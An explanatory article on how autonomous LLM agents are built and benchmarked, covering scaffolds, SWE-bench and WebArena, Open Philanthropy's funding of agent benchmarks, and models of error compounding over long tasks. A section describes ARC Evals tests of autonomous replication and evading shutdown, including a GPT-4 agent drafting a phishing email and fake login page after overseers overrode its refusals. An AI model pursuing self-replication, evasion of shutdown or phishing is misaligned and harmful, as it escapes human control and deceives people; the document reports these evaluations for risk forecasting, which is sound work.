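# Autonomous LLM agents in capability forecasting and benchmarking

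## What an LLM agent is and how a benchmark scores it

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, connected to a program that repeatedly carries out the actions the model chooses and returns the results to it. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, set out this definition in a 2023 call for benchmark proposals. A chatbot replies to a message with text, while an agent built on the same model can open files, run programs and click through websites, and can keep working until the job is done or the budget runs out. Well-known examples include the coding agents Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic.

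Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts. Forecasters treat the scores as evidence about what AI systems will be able to do in the coming years, and AI companies and policymakers also cite them. Leaderboards often leave out details of the set-up that affect how much readers can conclude from a score.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent turns this text into actions. The program first assembles a prompt containing the user's instruction, a description of the available tools and some facts about the computer, such as the current folder. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. For a tool call, the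 program runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The loop stops when the model produces a message instead of another tool call.

The prompt grows with every pass, but a model can handle only a limited number of tokens (word fragments) in one call. This limit is called its context window. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so the program has to shorten the history at some point. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a smaller list of items.

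Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, published the complete record of a small bug fix. Their agent ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a model that is now several generations old, but the loop has not changed much since. The bug was in a popular Python library for sending web requests. Every such request has a method name, such as GET. When a user's program supplied that name as raw bytes, the library turned it into text that still contained Python's byte marker and quotation marks, and the request failed with a "404 Not Found" error. The run went as follows:

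1. The agent received the bug report, a list of commands and some working rules. It searched for the file named in the report and got two matches, one of them in a folder of build products.
2. It opened the other match. The file viewer displayed the first 100 of 671 lines, and the faulty line was not among them.
3. It searched inside the file for the conversion function, got two line numbers, and jumped to the second one, line 428.
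4. It replaced that line with code that decodes a bytes value into ordinary text first. The program returned the edited file.
5. It wrote a short script that sends a request with the method name as bytes, and ran it. The script printed status 200, which means success.
6. It deleted the script and issued the "submit" command, which ended the run.

Before each command, the model wrote a few sentences of reasoning. A run's transcript, or trajectory, is the full record of its actions, outputs and observations.

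Despite the advice in the working rules to reproduce the bug before changing anything, the agent ran the script only after the edit, so its check in step 5 did not show that the edit had made the difference. The fix also passed the benchmark's stricter check. This task comes from SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects. The scorer applies the agent's change to the code and runs the project's unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a piece of software behaves as it should.

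### Model and scaffold

Researchers call the program around the model its scaffold, or harness. According to Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, it typically manages the tools, the prompts, what stays in the context window, what goes into longer-term memory, calls to other models, and steps such as self-critique or voting among several answers. Scaffolds vary widely in size. The core of mini-swe-agent, a widely used one, is about 100 lines of Python.

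Yang and colleagues held the model fixed and varied the scaffold on 300 SWE-bench tasks. GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% of them with only the ordinary Linux command line and 18% with purpose-built commands for searching, viewing and editing files. A search tool that displayed matches one at a time brought the score down to 12%, below the 15.7% that the agent reached with no special search tool, because the agent tended to page through every match and use up its budget. Keeping the full history in the prompt lowered the score by three points compared with the standard version, which kept only the last five observations in full. Three points is nine tasks out of 300, so luck may account for part of the smaller differences, but it is a less likely explanation for the gap between 11% and 18%.

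Newer models' scores still depend on the scaffold. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks checked by human annotators. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardized scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found smaller effects. Pass rates for the same models differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. However, the number of tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40.

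Changing the model usually matters more than changing the scaffold. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), reports that one scaffold scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with the later Claude Opus 4. Scaffold effects therefore seem smaller than those of a year or so of model progress, but they are often larger than the two-to-four-point gains that papers present as advances.

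A score therefore belongs to the model and scaffold together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise describes an agent evaluation as covering "the harness and the model working together." *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 22 benchmarks to estimate how much this matters for rankings. On its scale from 0 to 1, a 1 means that a ranking would hold up perfectly under new conditions of the same kind. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold scored between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of the underlying models, which would have to hold up when the scaffold changed as well as the tasks, scored between 0.148 and 0.841 depending on the benchmark. Such rankings are therefore much more reliable for a company choosing between finished products than for a forecaster who wants to know how far the models themselves have improved.

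Epoch AI recommends choosing a scaffold to suit the purpose of the evaluation. To compare models, evaluators can run all of them in one simple scaffold, as SWE-bench does on a leaderboard that uses only mini-swe-agent. To find out what the best systems can do, they need leading products such as Claude Code, though this makes the comparison less even. Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into the scaffold, prompts and computing budget to draw out a model's best performance.

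### The parts of a benchmark

Each task in an agent benchmark starts with an instruction, such as a bug report or a customer's request. The agent then works in an environment. For coding tasks, this is usually an isolated container holding a copy of the project, and for office or web tasks it may be a virtual machine or a mock website. The benchmark or the scaffold determines which tools the agent has, such as a browser, a terminal or a file editor. The environment can affect results for reasons unrelated to skill. Anthropic engineers found that if a container has no spare memory, a momentary spike in memory use can shut it down and end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

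Limits on time, tokens, steps or money are also part of the test. Yang and colleagues allowed $4 per task and automatically submitted whatever edits the agent had made when the money ran out. On the full SWE-bench, nearly 680 runs with GPT-4 Turbo hit that limit, and only 20 of the 286 successes came from them. A larger budget would probably have raised the score, though perhaps not by much, since many of those runs may have been stuck. A tight limit could lower the score far more for an agent that makes steady progress over many hours.

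Some benchmarks include a human baseline, a timed or scored attempt at the tasks by skilled people. Without one, it is hard to know whether a score of 40% reflects a weak agent or very hard tasks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found a comparison with humans in 32.4% of them. The time people need for a task can also measure its difficulty. Open Philanthropy asked for benchmarks that range from shorter, easier tasks to ones that would take an expert a few hours or more.

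### From attempts to a score

Benchmarks most often report the success rate, the share of tasks that the agent solved. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 286 of 2,294 tasks, a success rate of 12.47%. By early 2026 the best agents had passed 80% on the 500-task Verified subset. Because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators often have the agent attempt each task several times and average the results. Anthropic calls these attempts trials.

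A success rate treats a near miss the same as an immediate failure, which partial credit is meant to fix. In Anthropic's example, a customer service agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund has done better than one that fails immediately, and its score should reflect this. Open Philanthropy suggested several finer measures for long tasks: an expert's rating from 0 to 100 of how close the agent came, the number of times a human had to step in, or whether the agent can succeed from a half-finished state. Partial credit helps most when agents are weak and would otherwise all score near zero. Partial scores need careful interpretation, because the customer in the example still has no refund, and an agent could get a respectable average while finishing very little.

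A benchmark also needs a way to decide whether an attempt succeeded. For software, program tests are the natural choice. A SWE-bench solution counts only if the tests that failed before now pass and the others still pass. Such tests are fast, inexpensive and repeatable, but they measure only what they were written to check. In the bug fix above, the project's developers used a helper function that already existed in the library. The agent wrote new code to do the same job, which Yang and colleagues thought could be harder to maintain, but this difference did not affect its score.

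Where a task changes records or settings, the scorer can compare the final state of the environment with the intended one. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, for example, the scorer checks whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, checks in this way that an order went through. OSWorld, which covers whole desktop computers, inspects files, application settings and databases after the run. Like program tests, these checks mostly ignore how the agent reached the result. Anthropic recommends this because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate.

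Other tasks end in an answer. If there is only one right answer, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter, a program can compare the agent's text with it. A market study or a literature review has no single right answer, so a language model or a human expert has to judge it. A second language model with a written list of criteria can grade thousands of reports, but its verdicts vary between runs, and evaluators need to calibrate it against human experts. Expert graders remain the reference standard, but they are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree with each other. All of these methods produce errors, some large enough to change a benchmark's result.

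### How this differs from a question-and-answer test

Most older language model benchmarks are sets of questions. A typical one is GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. An agent benchmark such as SWE-bench adds a lot to this format.

| | GPQA-Diamond | SWE-bench, as Yang and colleagues ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A question and four possible answers | A bug report, a list of commands and working rules |
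| Environment | None | A copy of the project's code in a container |
| Tools | None | Commands to search, view and edit files and run programs |
| Main limit | Length of the response | $4 of model use per task |
| What the scorer checks | One letter | The changed code |
| Scoring rule | The letter matches the answer key | The project's tests pass |

A question-and-answer test has few parts, so the set-up has less room to influence the result. Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings with one model on GPQA-Diamond and got averages between 74% and 80%. Chance could explain that spread, since the test has only 198 questions. A wrong answer on GPQA-Diamond also affects only one question, whereas an agent that damages a file early in a task has to work with the damaged file from then on.

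### Construct validity

Even a flawlessly run benchmark may measure the wrong thing. Psychologists have long faced this problem because they test for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They use the term construct validity for how closely a measurement reflects what it is meant to measure. Open Philanthropy gives the example of measuring well-being with a single question, "How satisfied are you with your life?" A person with low well-being might give a high answer because admitting to unhappiness is embarrassing, and someone whose life is going well might give a low one.

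Bean and colleagues apply the idea to language models by splitting a benchmark into the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it and the metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, an older mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The task may not represent the phenomenon well, and the metric may not reflect how well the model can do the task. If SWE-bench is meant to measure the ability to do a software engineer's job, an agent could score well without that ability, for instance because the model saw the published fixes during training, or because the job involves much more than repairing isolated bugs. A capable agent could also score badly because its container ran out of memory.

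Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers in the review offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The papers date from 2018 to 2024 and cover language models in general, so these figures are weak evidence about the newest agent benchmarks. Still, construct validity is harder to establish for agent benchmarks, at least for Open Philanthropy's purpose of learning how much impact LLM agents will have on the world in the near future. Open Philanthropy preferred tasks from real professions and held game-based benchmarks to a higher bar, since there is no obvious way to translate skill at chess into real-world impact.

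## Why forecasters and funders chose to measure agents

Open Philanthropy opened its call for benchmarks of LLM agents on November 10, 2023, eight months after the release of GPT-4. Ajeya Cotra led the effort and announced it in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023), along with a smaller call for other research into the effects of language models. The benchmark call offered grants of $300,000 to $3 million. It closed in July 2024, after Open Philanthropy had awarded $25 million.

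### From advice to action

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that agents had had little impact so far, but based its argument on what they might soon do. A chatbot can write the first draft of a simple program, while a capable agent could also test it, debug it, search the web and ask colleagues for help, much as a software engineer does. Similarly, a chatbot can try to explain how to steal someone's identity, but a capable agent could carry out every step. In the slides for its webinar, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, Open Philanthropy added that this kind of autonomy underlies most accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, and that evaluators had especially neglected it.

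The funder wanted benchmarks from which researchers could extrapolate whether and when agents would be able to:

- replace or outperform people in professions that make up a large share of the labor market;
- cause large-scale destruction if they aimed to, for example by stealing or destroying billions of dollars in value, killing thousands of people or developing bioweapons;
- hugely speed up technological research and development, especially in AI itself, by automating the steps that hold it back.

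The right policy depends heavily on how capable agents will soon become. Open Philanthropy argued that if they will soon outperform people in every domain, governments might be justified in imposing very strict controls, up to a global ban on developing the most advanced models. But such rules would be a harmful overreach if the technology is overhyped.

### Same benchmark forecasts, different fears

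Experts disagreed widely about how soon AI would match or surpass people. Open Philanthropy cited a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other leading researchers, who took seriously the possibility that AI would surpass people in many critical areas "within this decade or the next". Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, put human-level AI 30 to 50 years away.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had shown that existing benchmarks did little to resolve the dispute. Its 169 participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records at short-term prediction. The third of participants most concerned about AI gave a median 7.5% chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100, while the least concerned third gave 0.01%. Yet both groups expected that by 2030 the best model would score about 87% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and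 about 89% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that four months of discussion between the experts and the superforecasters did not materially change either side's views.

When people with opposite views of the danger expect the same score, getting that score doesn't show who is right. A surprising score may not help much either. Models beat the forecasts on both tests, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk.

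One question in a follow-up project sharply divided participants. It asked whether ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar project would conclude by 2030 that the best models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The concerned group's median forecast was 28.3% and the skeptics' was 1%. The skeptics also expected to become more worried if an organization found that a model could replicate and adapt autonomously. Open Philanthropy took this as preliminary evidence that harder, more realistic tests could change minds.

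The Forecasting Research Institute published the full results of the follow-up in March 2024, with funding from Open Philanthropy, and they were less encouraging. Eleven concerned participants and eleven skeptics spent eight weeks looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their views closer together. The ARC Evals question was the best they found for both sides. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass people in most economically relevant fields by 2100 (the medians were 88% and 90%). They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Agent benchmarks bear mainly on timing, so they seem much better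 suited to settling arguments about the next few years, which was the funder's stated aim, than arguments about extinction.

### The first agent benchmarks

Several agent benchmarks already existed when the call opened. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments. Three were games, including a card game between teams of fish and a text-based household where the agent might have to put a pan on the dining table. The other five involved code, data or websites, with tasks such as making all the files in a folder read-only except the user's own. GPT-4 was the strongest model, but Liu and colleagues did not consider even it usable in practice.

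Other benchmarks focused on the web. *Mind2Web* (2023) used pages from real websites. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) criticised Mind2Web for limiting agents to pages saved in advance and for scoring their actions against a reference sequence, which ignores other valid routes to the goal. WebArena instead used working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a store management system, with 812 tasks and checks on whether the agent had achieved the goal. Five computer science graduate students completed 78% of a sample of 170 tasks, taking 110 seconds per task on average. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14% of the full set.

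Open Philanthropy considered such tasks realistic but far too modest. WebArena's tasks include finding the café nearest to a university library and canceling an order. Even if the next generation of agents could do all of them perfectly, it would be unclear how close those agents were to doing a whole job or causing serious harm. WebArena scores have since come close to the human figure, which graduate students set on tasks that took them about two minutes each. Steel.dev's leaderboard listed a system at 71.6% in October 2026, and researchers have moved on to harder versions such as *WebArena-Pro*, on which the best agent tested reached 37%.

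GAIA appeared two weeks after the call opened. Open Philanthropy listed it as an example of an eligible project and did not criticize it by name, but its tasks are also small. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, wrote 466 questions that take people between about 6 and 17 minutes, such as looking up how many patients enrolled in a particular acne trial. People answered 92% correctly and GPT-4 with plugins 15%. They kept the questions simple deliberately, arguing that tasks which are hard for people are not necessarily hard for AI, and that the arrival of artificial general intelligence depends on matching the average person's robustness on easy but fiddly questions. This is a reasonable case for a different kind of test, and it explains why a low GAIA score was informative in 2023, when models were already doing well on professional exams. A high score is harder to interpret.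 The best agent in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reached 64.8% on GAIA's 165 public questions, but that is little evidence of whether it could manage a project lasting several days.

### The ARC Evals tasks

The tests closest to what Open Philanthropy wanted came from ARC Evals, now called METR. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) studied what they called autonomous replication and adaptation. An AI system has this ability to the extent that it can make money, use the money to get more computing power, install itself on new machines and improve itself there, and change strategy when a plan fails. It does not have to be able to steal its own model file, because a person could leak or steal the file. Kinniment and colleagues worried that once a system could multiply outside human control, nobody could easily limit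 the harm it might do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies.

The 12 tasks were all meant to be easier than replicating in the real world, so an agent capable of replication should solve most or all of them. An agent that fails most of them is probably not capable of replication, but an agent might pass all 12 and still be unable to survive on its own.

Four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, attempted each task once. Nine of the 48 runs succeeded, all on four tasks: finding a password in a file system, making a phone call through an online service, listing the most-read BBC articles and looking up an election figure on Wikipedia. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included creating a Bitcoin wallet and setting up a language model on a rented server.

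One of the hardest tasks was to get a Harvard student's login details with a phishing email. The student had agreed to take part, and human overseers were to intercept any emails. A GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name, drafted an email based on what it found, and wrote a fake login page that looked nothing like the real one. It then tried to sign up for web hosting with a made-up email address and got stuck clicking the wrong part of the page. Ten times, the agent refused to continue. The overseers replaced each refusal with a statement that it would go ahead, because they wanted to measure what the agent could do rather than what it was willing to do.

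Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate, but that the results could not rule out replication by the next generation. Better scaffolds, further training or larger models could each make agents more capable. Further training may already have helped, since the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an early version, although OpenAI had trained it to be more helpful and harmless, not more autonomous. The tests also gave forecasters no trend to extend, and Kinniment and colleagues knew of no evidence that scores on such tasks rise smoothly as models grow. To provide such a trend, METR later built the time horizon, a measure based on the length of the tasks that agents can complete.

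### The three Cs

Open Philanthropy mainly asked for benchmarks with construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale. It wanted high scores to make skeptics much more open to the idea that agents could soon automate large parts of important professions or pose catastrophic risks, and low scores to make worried experts less worried for now.

Open Philanthropy wanted tests to differ as little as possible from the real working environment for the sake of construct validity, even if the result was messy. It gave the example of preparing a nice meal for four people, one of them vegetarian, on a fixed budget and within two hours. The agent would have to order the ingredients online, hire a cook through another site and tell the cook what to do. No program could score the dinner, but the task requires planning and dealing with people, as many real jobs do.

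A consequential task is one that would clearly matter if an agent could do it. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, gave an extreme example when he proposed asking an AI system to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Open Philanthropy set a lower bar of a few hours' work for an expert in a fairly common and well-paid profession. Anthropic had set a similar bar of two to eight hours for the tests in its safety policy. Working time is easy to measure, but it is an imperfect guide to importance, since copying a thousand addresses by hand also takes hours.

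On a continuous scale, scores rise gradually as agents improve, which gives some warning. Open Philanthropy admitted that it did not know how to guarantee this. Scores on several language model benchmarks had recently jumped from below 10% to above 50%. Besides partial credit, it suggested breaking large tasks into smaller ones. The phishing task, for instance, contains separate tests of researching a person, writing an email and copying a login page. Another option was to choose tasks with no obvious upper limit. Most tasks in MLAgentBench, an early benchmark of machine learning research, involve improving a smaller model or another piece of software, and a better agent can keep finding improvements.

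The funder was willing to give up a lot in exchange:

| Usual virtue of a benchmark | What Open Philanthropy would accept instead |
|---|---|
| Cheap and easy to run | Single tasks that take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars |
| Cheap, objective scoring | Grading by human judgment |
| Exact reproducibility | Different outcomes when the same agent repeats a task |
| Many tasks | Ten or twenty tasks |

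Using so few tasks makes scores imprecise. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 50%. On 20 independent pass-or-fail tasks, it would score between 30% and 70% about 95% of the time. On 812 independent tasks, the number in WebArena, the range would be roughly 47% to 53%, though WebArena's real precision is lower because its tasks are variations on 241 templates. A set of 20 tasks could therefore reveal a jump from near-zero to near-total success but could easily miss a year of moderate progress. This makes partial credit more important, because it provides more information from each expensive attempt. A benchmark of highly consequential tasks may measure gradual progress poorly unless its designers score the intermediate steps well.

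### Grants and later calls

Some of the money went to measuring Open Philanthropy's third concern, the automation of AI research. Open Philanthropy gave $397,350 to Matthew Kenney for evaluations of how far agents could speed up AI research. Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group* (2024) records another $1,052,500 for the same purpose, and Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University* page lists $863,143 for a similar benchmark led by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. The three grants total about $2.3 million.

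Governments soon used benchmarks that the call had funded. The British and American AI safety institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. Governments also helped fund the development of tests. The UK institute ran its own request for evaluations and agent scaffolds aimed at extreme risks, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory partly funded WebArena.

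By early 2025, Open Philanthropy thought that capability tests were falling behind the models. Its *Request for Proposals* on improving capability evaluations, launched around the start of February, noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten people in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, the best score had risen from under 2% to 25% shortly after its release. These jumps mattered more than before because companies had begun to make "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to take a certain step, such as improving security or pausing training, if its model crosses a capability threshold. Such a commitment works only if someone can reliably tell when the model has crossed it.

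The new call again accepted only agent benchmarks, and it was stricter than the old one:

- Tasks had to relate directly to a global catastrophic risk. The priorities were AI research, cyberattacks, rapid mastery of unfamiliar adversarial environments, and skills for undermining human oversight. Replacing workers was no longer a goal in its own right.
- The difficulty would probably have to rise from a few hours of a typical expert's time to days or more for world-class experts.
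- Ideally, strong performance would "rule in" a risk, meaning that it would be compelling evidence that the model could cause serious harm. The ARC Evals tasks could at best help to rule one out.

Open Philanthropy also offered funding for two problems that no single benchmark can solve: the weak scientific understanding of how capabilities grow and relate to each other, and outside evaluators' limited access to models. It stopped taking applications in April 2025 and directed later applicants to its general AI governance program.

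### Do better benchmarks speed up AI?

Measuring agents could make them more capable sooner, because a good benchmark helps developers see which designs work and impressive scores attract investment. Cotra expected the funding to bring superhuman AI closer, but believed that better shared knowledge and safety rules tied to measured capabilities would outweigh the harm. Before launching the calls, she asked 47 fairly senior people who worked full time on reducing existential risk from AI for their views. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Eleven said their first instinct was to feel torn.

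The survey's main purpose was to check whether Cotra was acting against the wishes of most of her colleagues, and it makes that unlikely. It is weak evidence about the effect itself, because nobody had measured that effect and the respondents came from one community. The safety researcher Nate Soares, one of the respondents who said they had no idea, focused more on his doubts about the benefits than on the harm. He thought that evaluations might create a false sense of security, and that there was no workable plan for what to do once they detected dangerous capabilities. If-then commitments partly address the second worry, provided that companies keep them.

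Critics later objected to particular grants. Princeton received $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, and Carnegie Mellon received $547,452 for a benchmark of office and software work led by Graham Neubig. Both professors also develop agents. Narasimhan co-authored SWE-agent, and Neubig, who co-authored WebArena, co-founded a company that makes an open-source coding agent. Open Philanthropy had excluded projects whose main aim was a better agent, but it required every project to include results from at least one baseline agent, and a badly built baseline would make models look weaker than they are. Some overlap between measuring agents and improving them is therefore hard to avoid. The webinar slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, suggest keeping some benchmarks private. Private benchmarks would help developers less, but their results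 would also be harder for outsiders to check.

### Are language models a dead end?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a different reason for doubt. Open Philanthropy quoted his view that a "system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence" and his prediction that researchers would abandon the current type of language model within a few years. If he was right, agents built on these models would soon stop improving, and the effort to measure them would be wasted.

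The case for benchmarks holds even if LeCun is right. If there is a ceiling, agents will keep scoring low on hard tasks year after year, which should reassure people who fear rapid progress. LeCun co-authored GAIA, a benchmark on which people outscored GPT-4 by 77 points. The best result in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* closed roughly two thirds of that gap within two years, though on a subset of the questions. Three years after the call, the leading agents still run on language models, so LeCun's prediction about timing looks wrong. His claim about language alone is harder to test because many current models also learn from images, and Open Philanthropy's definition of an agent included such models from the start.

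### Would trials and usage data reveal more?

Some researchers would rather study AI in use. Open Philanthropy cited Vera Liao, who argued that evaluation should center on how people will use models. It partly agreed, and its companion call invited randomized trials of productivity, surveys of users, interviews with companies that deploy agents, collections of real cases, and expert forecasts. Open Philanthropy closed the call in May 2024 after granting $2 million, less than a tenth of what it granted through the benchmark call. It had expected these proposals to vary more in how well they served its goals.

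Trials and usage data capture things that benchmarks leave out, such as whether workers trust an agent and whether a company reorganizes around it. But they describe products already in use, whereas evaluators can run a benchmark on a model before its release. Usage data would show large-scale harm only after it had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that near-term economic effects did little to explain the disagreement over extinction risk, while demonstrations of dangerous capabilities mattered to both sides. This supports Open Philanthropy's priorities where catastrophe is the concern. The case for those priorities is weaker for predicting job losses, which depend on employers' decisions as well as on what agents can do.

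## Theory: how errors add up over many steps

An agent that is reliable on individual steps can still often fail at long tasks, because a single uncorrected mistake can spoil the whole result. Simple probability models show how large this effect could be. Forecasters also use them to estimate how long a task an agent could finish with 99% reliability, which is hard to measure directly.

### Independent steps

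Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the task with probability p^n. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate the number of steps, H, at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives H = ln(s) / ln(p).

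| Accuracy per step | Success on 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task that an agent can manage. LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, where he called this type of language model "doomed" on a slide. Sinha and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a single-step test, but it makes feasible tasks about ten times longer.

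In their experiments, models had to look up numbers in a list and add them in one response. The longest sum that GPT-5 could get right at least 80% of the time had 2,176 numbers, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If errors were independent, these lengths would correspond to accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95% per number.

### Recovery

Real agents can notice and undo some of their mistakes. If an agent makes an error on a share e of its steps and repairs a share r of those errors, it leaves an unrepaired error with probability e(1 − r) per step. Its chance of completing a task of n steps is (1 − e(1 − r))^n. With a 1% error rate and 80% of errors repaired, 0.2% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and success on 100 steps rises from 37% to about 82%. The task length at which success falls to 50% grows from 69 steps to 346. Repairing 90% of errors instead of 80% would double that length.

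A repair rate of 80% is probably optimistic for many agents. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that the agent never recovered to solve the task in 69.5% of runs that contained a mistake. If an agent repaired 30% of its errors, the success rate in the 100-step example would be about 50%. The comparison is rough because the paper's figure is per run, the repair rate is per error, and a run may contain several errors.

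An agent usually has to notice an error before it can repair it. The CUA-Recovery benchmark starts agents in 2,250 desktop states that already contain a mistake, and according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), agents were aware of the error at most 44% of the time. Training on examples of successful repairs may help. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a model trained this way scored 15.3 points higher on one computer-use benchmark and 10.8 points higher on another, even when it started from a clean state. Such training may also teach other skills, so better recovery may not account for the whole gain.

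### The half-life model

Steps are awkward to count, since one step might be a short command and another might write a whole file. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length by the time a person needs for the task. Ord assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of these human minutes, however far it has already got. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, calls this chance the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate produces the same curve as radioactive decay:

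S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the success rate on tasks that take a person time t, and h is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work half the time finishes a two-day job less often, since it has to succeed on both days.

Setting S(t) to 80% gives t = h × log2(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. The task length for 90% reliability is about a seventh of the half-life, and for 99% it is about a seventieth. An agent with a half-life of one hour could do 19-minute tasks with 80% reliability but only 52-second tasks with 99%.

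Ord compared the half-life model with METR's results on 170 software and reasoning tasks. METR had fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results, using two parameters per agent, whereas the half-life model uses one. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well overall, but did not run a formal statistical test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, METR estimated a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks. From the 59-minute figure, the half-life model predicts an 80% success rate on 19-minute tasks, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

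Other agents' results fit Ord's model less well. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% lengths four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths, compared with about three times in the model. These gaps are all larger than the model predicts, though they are not independent evidence against it because all the agents attempted the same tasks.

### Falling and rising hazards

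If the hazard falls over time, an agent that has got through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in each further minute. This could happen if choosing an approach is the main difficulty, or if agents repair many of their later mistakes. The hazard could rise if mistakes lead to further mistakes, or if the growing history makes later steps harder.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant hazard and accepted new estimates based on the Weibull, a more flexible curve that can be written as S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k). When k is 1, this is the half-life model. The hazard falls over the course of a task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

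Changing k matters most far from the 50% point. For an agent with a 50% length of one hour, lowering k from 1 to 0.6 cuts the 80% length from 19 minutes to 9 minutes and the 99% length from 52 seconds to 3 seconds. It also raises success on four-hour tasks from 6% to 20%. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull but gives 99% lengths about 20 times longer. Ord therefore called estimates at that level of reliability "deeply uncertain".

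The hazard may only appear to fall, as Ord had pointed out in a footnote to the original paper. An agent with a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the rest would complete 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks. Its success rate would drop by more than half over the first hour but only by about a fifth over the second, even though the hazard is constant within every task. This happens because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind.

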